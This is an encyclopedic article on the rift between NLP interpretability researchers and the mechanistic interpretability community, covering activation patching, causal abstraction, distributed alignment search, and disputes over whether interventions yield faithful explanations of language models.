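# NLP interpretability researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community: their split and the dispute over faithful explanations

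## Two research communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two groups of researchers have applied it to language models. The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle human language. Its members publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and have met since 2018 at the BlackboxNLP workshop. The younger group, which calls its subject "mechanistic interpretability", grew from the work of Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and from the AI-safety movement, many of whose members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The two groups often use the same methods on the same models, but they have argued about who discovered what, what "mechanistic" means, and when an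 explanation describes what a network really computes.

### The basic tools

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In every layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components process that information. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point in this process for a given input. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that researchers like because it is small and public, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and the list it updates for each token holds 768 numbers. At the end, the model gives each of about 50,000 possible next tokens a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

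A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, a researcher collects its activations on many words, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, trains the classifier on some of the words and tests it on the rest. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

A circuit is a small set of components that, on the researcher's account, carries out one behaviour. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary". To find out which components matter for this, researchers use activation patching. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the procedure in a 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer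 & Glossary*. On the IOI sentence it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence above (the clean run) and save its activations. The model favours "Mary".
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the model again (the corrupted run). The right answer is now "John". The number of tokens stays the same, so every position in one sentence has a counterpart in the other.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but pause at one component, for instance a single attention head, overwrite its activation with the saved one from the clean run, and let the model finish.
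4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary".

The usual measure is the difference between the two names' logits. Writing $z$ for a logit, the model computes the probability of a token $w$ as $e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. The sum is the same for both names and cancels, so

$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}.$$

This separates the choice between the names from the model's other predictions, such as whether a name should come next at all. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises it from −3 to 2, that head's activation carries most of the information that distinguishes the two sentences for this task. If the difference barely changes, the activation has little effect on its own.

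Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small using patching and a refinement of it. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops the "name mover" heads from attending to the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name. Nanda admired the work but pointed out that patching reliably showed that some signal suppressed the repeated name, without showing what the signal was. It appears to be two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. The network also has backup heads that take over when a researcher deletes a name mover, so measuring the damage from deleting a part can understate that part's importance.

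Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what the network actually computes. Someone might explain the answer "Mary" by saying that the model knows people do not hand milk to themselves. That is plausible, but if Wang and colleagues are right, the network uses a cruder method, finding the repeated name and suppressing it. NLP researchers distinguished faithful explanations from merely plausible ones during a dispute that began in 2019 over whether the weights an attention head gives to different words explain a model's decision. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) trace part of that dispute to a disagreement over whether an explanation has to be faithful by definition. Researchers who study circuits also use the word in a measurable sense, calling a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full model's performance on the task.

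### Four meanings of one word

Saphra, of Harvard, and Wiegreffe, then at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, wrote their paper because researchers kept asking what made some interpretability work "mechanistic". They were not alone in finding the term slippery. Nanda, asked for a definition on the podcast AXRP (2023), called the question "annoyingly fuzzy". Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses:

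- In the **narrow technical** sense, mechanistic work discovers causal mechanisms inside the network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a causal model (the causes) into others (the effects). The work has to concern the activations between input and output, and it has to establish cause.
- In the **broad technical** sense, the word covers any description of a model's internals, whether of its activations or of its weights, the numbers fixed by training.
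- In the **narrow cultural** sense, it covers whatever the mechanistic community produces.
- In the **broad cultural** sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A piece of work can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another. One example is the work on induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. When a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again, one attention head marks B with the information that A came just before it. A second head, the induction head, uses that information to attend from the later A back to B, and raises the probability that B comes next. This work can be compared with a linear probe without a follow-up intervention, a behavioural test that uses only inputs and outputs, and ROME, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov on where a model stores facts.

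| Case | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | No: shows correlation only | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Yes |
| Behavioural test | No | No | Depends on who ran it | Yes, if offered as interpretability |
| ROME | Yes, for its patching experiments | Yes | No, on Nanda's list | Yes |

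ROME is hard to classify. Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added noise to its activations for the words "Eiffel Tower", and then restored single activations to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". This is a form of activation patching. They then edited the weights of one layer so that the model answered "Rome". Nanda credited this paper with activation patching, which he listed as a core mechanistic technique, but he put ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques", along with probing and saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as a sign that the field's boundary was no longer based on method. Nanda's choice is partly defensible, since his entry under ROME describes the editing procedure, and changing a fact in a model is different from explaining how the model recalls it. But no technical definition excludes probing while including probe-like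 studies by members of the community, and by 2024 many such studies were labeled mechanistic.

Some researchers want a definition stricter than any of these four, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it gives the complete causal path from input to output. This definition draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a true simplification of a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that induction heads fall short of this standard because one would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. Nanda's guide, however, classes induction heads as an end-to-end circuit. The two sides agree about what the heads do but disagree about how much of the path a researcher may leave unexplained. Most early mechanistic work does not meet the stricter definition.

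### How the groups came apart

NLP researchers were publishing close analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They first studied recurrent networks, the predecessors of today's models, and asked, for example, whether a network tracks the grammatical number of a distant subject. Interest grew when the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, came to dominate the standard language tasks. BlackboxNLP quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL added a dedicated interpretability track to its main meeting.

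Olah came from computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. There was growing evidence that these maps could mislead, and Olah has recalled a senior colleague at Google dismissing all interpretability research because of them. He wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to look again, and "mechanistic" first appeared in public in March 2020, in a series of online articles about circuits in an image classifier. The name made sense as a contrast with saliency maps, but less sense as a contrast with NLP, where saliency had always been a side interest and researchers already studied attention, neurons and the geometry of activations. But few machine-learning researchers paid attention to NLP. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning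 conference, cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models and kept the name. They now compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, became a main route into the community. Until mid-2023 the community shared most of its results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know that the community existed, and its members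 could easily mistake the NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest.

Complaints began when the newcomers started submitting to academic conferences. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of the ROME paper, wrote in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling language models through their representations "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". Jacob Andreas of MIT remarked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel said that many of the claims in another piece had already been published. Michael Saxon complained that people studying large models ignored the ACL literature, but he partly blamed the NLP field, saying its rules on preprints made it harder for young researchers to publicise their work early. ACL has since dropped those rules.

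### How much was reinvention?

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the complaint with several parallels between older NLP work and newer mechanistic work, some stronger than others.

Activation patching, the method the mechanistic community came to rely on most, is the clearest case. Nanda's widely used introductory guide traced the technique to ROME in 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. One, by Jesse Vig and colleagues, including Belinkov, studied gender bias in language models. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts presented the other at BlackboxNLP, the NLP interpretability community's own workshop. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, are a similar case. Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a version through ACL in 2022, a year before the best-known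 version from the safety side.

Whether mechanistic researchers reinvented probing depends on the method. Several mechanistic papers train linear probes on labelled examples, as NLP researchers had done for years, and there Andreas's joke is fair. NLP researchers had also learned from embarrassing results with random baselines how easily probes mislead, and newcomers who skipped that literature risked repeating the mistakes. Sparse autoencoders are harder to call a reinvention. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use a probe to test for a property chosen in advance, whereas an autoencoder produces candidate directions without being given any properties to look for, and researchers must then interpret them. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the autoencoder as an unsupervised probe and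 say that it has the same weakness as earlier probes, since finding a direction does not show that the network uses it. They are right about the weakness, but the method still does something that supervised probes could not. It also has precedents, including 2018 NLP work on sparse word representations.

The comparison between neuron analysis and circuits gives the complaint the least support. From 2017 onwards, researchers found single neurons in language models that tracked sentiment or grammatical number, and many checked their findings by intervening on the neurons. They also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. Looking for parts with an interpretable function was therefore an established practice, but working out how those parts combine was much newer. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the work on induction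 heads went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads by explaining how two heads interact, and that it excited NLP researchers.

Sometimes the mechanistic interpretability community published an idea first. The logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions as if they came from the final layer, first appeared in a pseudonymous LessWrong post in 2020. The academic papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite alongside it are from 2022 and later.

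The newcomers had reasons for keeping their distance. Nanda, who warned readers that he was biased, wrote that mechanistic work felt distinct in its culture, its "general research taste" and the kinds of evidence its members cared about. He thought the best evidence came from reading an algorithm off the weights, and that interventions such as patching were somewhat less rigorous but more scalable. He also thought that other researchers who studied model internals were less likely to take one concrete task and try to understand it completely, and that work on "explainable AI" tended to focus more on whether an explanation helped a user than on whether it was true of the network. The same year, he offered people new to the field a reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. When a reader asked why safety researchers dismissed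 academic interpretability, Nanda replied that he had not read it widely and might just be a chauvinist, but he thought much of it relied too heavily on neat abstractions such as syntax trees and paid too little attention to what goes on inside the model.

That last charge is a fair description of most probing papers, since a probe can detect a syntax tree in the activations without showing how the network built it or uses it. It is wrong about the NLP researchers who were already intervening on activations, including those who introduced patching. It also seems inconsistent with the mechanistic community's showpiece, the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues established through interventions rather than by reading weights.

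In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the safety researcher Lee Sharkey (2025) answers the charge of reinvention differently. Sharkey accepts that the field inherited almost all of its concepts and methods, but traces them to computational neuroscience and the connectionist psychology of earlier decades. Sparse dictionaries, for example, go back to models of vision from the 1990s. Replying to a reader, Sharkey thought that knowing this older work would have saved the community some time, though not a great deal, and called the boundary of the field "fairly arbitrary". If Sharkey is right about these origins, NLP researchers cannot claim all the missing credit for earlier work, although they were the people working on language models at the time.

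Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with the field's new popularity, its opportunities and much of its energy. Philanthropists close to the safety movement had put millions of dollars into mechanistic research, and students were asking for the subject by name. NLP researchers responded by adopting the label, which Saphra and Wiegreffe think produced the broad cultural sense of "mechanistic". They regret that a shared name can hide the fact that the two groups are still duplicating each other's work.

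Their history deserves some caution. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI safety, and to the NLP group if its lead authors have close ties to ACL interpretability. Sorting papers by social ties will show a social divide almost regardless of what the papers contain. Their account of the mood in 2023 relies on a handful of tweets, mostly from NLP academics. Both authors come from the NLP side and presented the paper at BlackboxNLP, though they consulted Olah and Nanda while writing it. The order of publications is still reliable, because anyone can check the dates. It is less clear how often mechanistic papers ignored relevant NLP work. A citation count like the one Saphra made for ICML could settle this, but the paper does not include one.

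### The word in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still defend strict definitions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish the field by its ambition to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and by its safety motive. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits its definition to explanations that are falsifiable and trace the causal process from end to end.

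Most usage, however, has become broader. Kowalska (2025) counts the analysis of representations and the visualisation of patterns as mechanistic, along with causal tests. The narrow cultural sense has become hard to apply, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Bau, of the ROME paper, and Geiger, of the 2020 patching paper. Nanda once classed probes as non-mechanistic, but in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to whatever methods help with safety problems in current models.

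By 2026 the broad technical sense of "mechanistic" was the usual one. When a forum reader asked whether people really call work on linear probes mechanistic, another said yes and pointed to the posters at that year's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML. Writers who mean the original project of reverse engineering now tend to call it "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

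## Causal abstraction: when a network can be said to run an algorithm

The strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation rests on the theory of causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues developed it alongside activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention. They treat an explanation as an algorithm that the network might be running, and test whether changing one step of the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations. If it always does, the algorithm is a faithful but simplified account of what the network computes.

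### The condition

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. A short algorithm is also a causal model, with far fewer variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant and letting everything downstream run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable takes when the model runs on a different input. That input is called the source, and the input the model is currently running on is called the base.

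Comparing a network $N$ with an algorithm $A$ takes two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

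for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all its variables. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the network and the algorithm must also agree when nobody patches anything.

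*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation can hold without determining which part of the network corresponds to a given variable of the algorithm. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the programme's main theoretical paper, shows that any such simplification consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the many values of a group into a few.

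### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a task that psychologists have used to test chimpanzees and infants. The subject sees two pairs of things and must judge whether they show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. With numbers, the question is whether $(x_1 = x_2)$ has the same truth value as $(x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is yes for (1,1,3,3), where both pairs match, and for (1,2,3,4), where neither does. It is no for (1,2,3,3), where only the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first two numbers are equal, and $B_2$, whether the last two are equal, then compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

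Their network has two hidden layers of four units. The first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

Write $a = h_1 + h_2$, which is the size of the difference in the first pair, and $b = h_3 + h_4$ for the second pair. The second layer computes $\max(0, a-b)$, $\max(0, b-a)$, $a$ and $b$, and the output is

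$$y = \max\big(0,\; |a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b)\big).$$

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. If both pairs are equal, $y$ is 0. If only one pair is equal, $y$ is a hundredth of the other pair's difference, which is small but positive. If both pairs differ, the negative term normally wins and $y$ is 0 again. The sign of the 0.99 matters. With a plus, (1,2,3,4) would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer no. (The rule breaks down if one difference is more than 199 times the other, which cannot happen with the inputs of 0 and 1 that the algorithm takes in the paper.)

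To align the two, assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and read $B_1$ as true when they are equal. Do the same with $h_3$, $h_4$ and $B_2$, and ignore the second layer. Now patch the first pair of units, using (1,2,3,3) as the source:

| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3,3), the source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| (1,1,3,3) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
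| (1,1,3,3), patched | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| (1,1,3,4) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| (1,1,3,4), patched | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The first patch flips the answer from yes to no, as the algorithm predicts when $B_1$ changes from true to false. This is weak evidence on its own, since the source's answer was also no and the two units might just carry that answer forward. The second patch rules this out, because the base and the source both give no but the patched network gives yes, since both comparisons are now false. Only a variable that means "the first pair is equal" would produce both results.

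### Searching a trained network

Training rarely produces units this tidy. Geiger and colleagues looked for the same algorithm in a network that had learned the task, but no grouping of neurons matched it. They found it only after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing them with a different set of axes.

A two-neuron example from *Causal Abstraction* shows why. The neurons store two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on axes tilted by 20 degrees, and the output is 1 only if both bits are 1. Input (0,1) produces the activations (0.34, 0.94), and input (1,1) produces (1.28, 0.60). Suppose a researcher wants to copy $x_1$ alone from the second run into the first. Copying the first neuron gives (1.28, 0.94), which corresponds to no input, and the output stays at 0 although the algorithm gives 1. The network stores $x_1$ along the direction (0.94, −0.34). Copying only the activation's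 component along this direction gives (1.28, 0.60), and the output becomes 1.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the answer.
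3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate both activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers agree with the recorded ones as often as possible. The weights of the network stay fixed, as does the algorithm.
5. Score the result on pairs that played no part in the training.

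If the columns of a matrix $R$ are the $k$ perpendicular directions of unit length that the search has found, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers still use the method in much this form. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same cycle of rotating, swapping and rotating back, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) relies on it to argue that a Llama model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

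A rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that matches parts of the activations to variables. Using only rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. This assumption comes from experience with networks and from connectionist work of the 1980s, and is not part of the definition of causal abstraction.

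### What a score below 100% means

An IIA of 90% needs to be compared with a baseline. If the network solves the task and the algorithm predicts a changed answer on only 40% of the test pairs, a patch that does nothing would score 60%.

Any shortfall means that the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network under that map. *Causal Abstraction* allows for this with a graded version of the condition, which measures how far apart the two routes end up on average. The average does not show whether the failures are scattered or all come from one kind of input. An imperfect match can still be informative. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that mistakes one unequal pair for an equal one. An algorithm that included this exception would fit perfectly, but the simpler algorithm might explain more, and it lets us say that the network has made an error.

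A low score does not show that the network lacks the variable either. The search may have been run on the wrong layer, allowed too few dimensions or trained badly, or the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Because of that last possibility, researchers are tempted to try more flexible maps.

### Any algorithm, if the map is free enough

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens when they do. This was largely an argument among academics: the critics worked at ETH Zürich and EPFL, though one of them, Julian Minder, had support from the safety programme MATS. They proved that with no restriction on the alignment map, other than that it be reversible and treat each layer separately, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. The theorem makes five assumptions:

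- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
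- The network solves the task.

Given these, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. The popular summary, "any network can be matched to any algorithm", leaves out the condition that the algorithm must solve the task. The result is damaging even with that condition, because two algorithms may reach the same answers by entirely different steps, and the theorem implies that the network runs both.

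The proof constructs a map that in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, which the network only has to output. Each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can recode them so that every single coordinate identifies the entire input. Patching one coordinate then produces a combination that no ordinary input produces, because that coordinate identifies the source input while the rest identify the base input. The map can be defined to send this new combination back to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

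Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. Using a small three-layer network and the equality task, they compared three kinds of map: single neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network that can transform the activations nonlinearly. In the trained network, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the two equality variables are easiest to find in the early layers. But the nonlinear maps gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA.

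They also tried indirect object identification on Pythia, a family of public language models. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With bending maps, they reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the untrained ones. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave almost perfect IIA at every stage of its training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. It was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, however, so part of the IIA may come from the rotations themselves.

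An untrained network does not solve the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption. It also fails the original definition, which requires agreement on ordinary inputs. The 100% scores on untrained models are therefore evidence against IIA as a measure, while the argument against the definition itself depends on the theorem.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from finite data or that it will work on new inputs. In the equality task, one of the three algorithms copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the information was present and that the map lacked the capacity to use it. In the name task, IIA on the test set was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

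NLP researchers had already met this problem in the debate over probes, where they found that a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself, so its success reveals little about the network. They proposed various ways of weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Intervening on the network was supposed to avoid the problem, but Sutter and colleagues show that it recurs with the alignment map.

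### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They see it as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They separate the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether the algorithm explains anything. The answer to the first depends on the class of maps one allows, and they are willing to allow any class, because even a bizarre map gives a researcher real control over the network's output.

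An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the permissive definition allows. In it, a circuit for the equality task has two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing uses it. $D_2$ computes the entire answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies $D_2$. The variables can be renamed so that $B_1$ is $D_1$ and $B_2$ is true exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. This renaming is reversible, and it turns the circuit into the two-comparison algorithm. Under the permissive definition, the circuit therefore runs that algorithm, although it never compares the second pair as a separate step. Geiger and colleagues grant that many people will find this wrong, and they attribute that reaction to intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

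Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in untested cases. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system handles new inputs through the same internal variables, and a map foreign to how the system works gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues think this partly justifies a preference for linear maps. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear methods helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

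This reply works against some of the experiments. Requiring maps to generalise would rule out the one that failed on new names. But the reply does not restore the original hope that causal abstraction alone would define faithfulness, and three difficulties remain.

Ordinary held-out data is too easy a test. The maps for untrained Pythia models scored 100% on unseen sentences and failed only when the names were also new. Nobody has said how different the new inputs must be, and a map may also fail on them because it had too little training data.

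Second, the evidence for linear maps is partly circular. Geiger and colleagues list many variables that researchers have located with linear methods, from sentiment to the state of a board game, but those researchers assumed linearity in their search. Small recurrent networks are known to store sequences non-linearly. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, point to days of the week, which models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which models arrange in a helix.

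Third, Geiger and colleagues understate how much the objection matters in practice. They write that Sutter's team could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first input, but the team could learn the other maps, which were often nearly perfect.

Prediction is still the most useful part of the reply because it can also include failures. If a network relies on a narrow trick, a faithful account should predict where the trick fails. Geiger and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing maps and expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues also advise deciding case by case.

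### Testing the tests

Two papers from 2026 examine the measures themselves. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of ten systems whose correct high-level description is known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the 6502 processor. It compares more than thirty measures on correct descriptions and on deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the two, which supports the general approach. But IIA did poorly, detecting subtle planted errors in only two of six experiments, partly because it checks only the final output, so the steps in between can be wrong without affecting the score.

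Their replacement, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It intervenes on several variables at once and also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to test whether they are irrelevant. About 30 interventions were usually enough, though finding an error that affects a fraction $p$ of inputs takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions. The same team designed both the measure and the benchmark, and the only language-model architecture they included was a transformer compiled from a known program, so how well the measure works on trained models remains an open question. The measure also takes the alignment map as given, so a sufficiently contorted map could still pass, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

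Restricting researchers to linear maps does not fully solve that problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a layer with two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs by some property, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. A linear map can join the two so that patching the property changes the output, even though the network never connects them. They proved that this is possible whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough, with a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they used such a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have and the model had no reason to learn.

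Their second case is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed the rule it tests. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable. Setting that variable to zero should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear adjustment in two dimensions, and the patch then worked. But when they deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add. This is strong evidence that the patch did not find a real one, but not proof, because networks can compensate for deleted parts. The model may still store a real carry variable in some non-linear form. The paper treats the subspace illusion, which safety researchers had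 described in 2023, as a special case of the same effect.

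## The subspace illusion: can a successful intervention mislead?

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda (2023) described the subspace illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a criticism of distributed alignment search (DAS) and similar methods, which learn the direction to patch. They argued that patching a learned direction can change the answer just as an algorithm predicts, even though the network never uses that direction to compute the answer. Makelov and Lange did the work in the safety programme MATS, with Nanda supervising, and took the word "illusion" from earlier findings, including one about the language model BERT. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the mostly Stanford-based developers of DAS, responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that the phenomenon was common but denied that it was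 an illusion.

The dispute was friendly. Makelov and colleagues thanked Geiger for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Geiger, an author of the reply to their criticism, also became a co-author of the version of the criticism published at the ICLR conference, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### How two useless directions make a working one

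A patch along a direction can change the output only if two conditions hold. The source and base activations must differ along that direction, or there is nothing to copy, and the later parts of the network must respond to the change. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can satisfy these conditions by combining two others:

- A **causally disconnected** direction differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network responds to it, whatever value it takes.
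- A **dormant** direction could change the output, but it has nearly the same value on all normal inputs, so swapping one normal value for another does almost nothing.

Patching along either one alone has no effect. The illusory direction is their sum, scaled to unit length:

$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

If the two inputs differ by $D$ along the disconnected direction, a patch along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions moves the activation by $D/2$ along the dormant direction. The network responds to this movement, which no normal input would have caused.

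Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that multiplies its input $x$ by (1,0,1) to get three hidden units, then adds the units up with weights (0,2,1). The output is always $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input through. Patching from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1 gives:

| Patched direction | Hidden units | Output |
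|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0,0,1) | (1,0,5) | 5 |
| Illusory direction, (1,1,0)/√2 | (3,2,1) | 5 |

To detect the illusion, they remove the part of a learned direction that the later weights map to zero, then patch along the rest. If the network really uses the direction, the effect should remain.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on the third unit, the supposedly faithful direction. Its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer too.

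This result depends on the length of the effective part. A patch uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to apply it, so the effect shrinks with the square of the length, here to a fifth. Rescaling that part to unit length brings the output back to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, Makelov's code does rescale, and this would make the supposed illusion look even larger. The second claim follows only from putting the rescaled vectors into a formula derived for unscaled ones.

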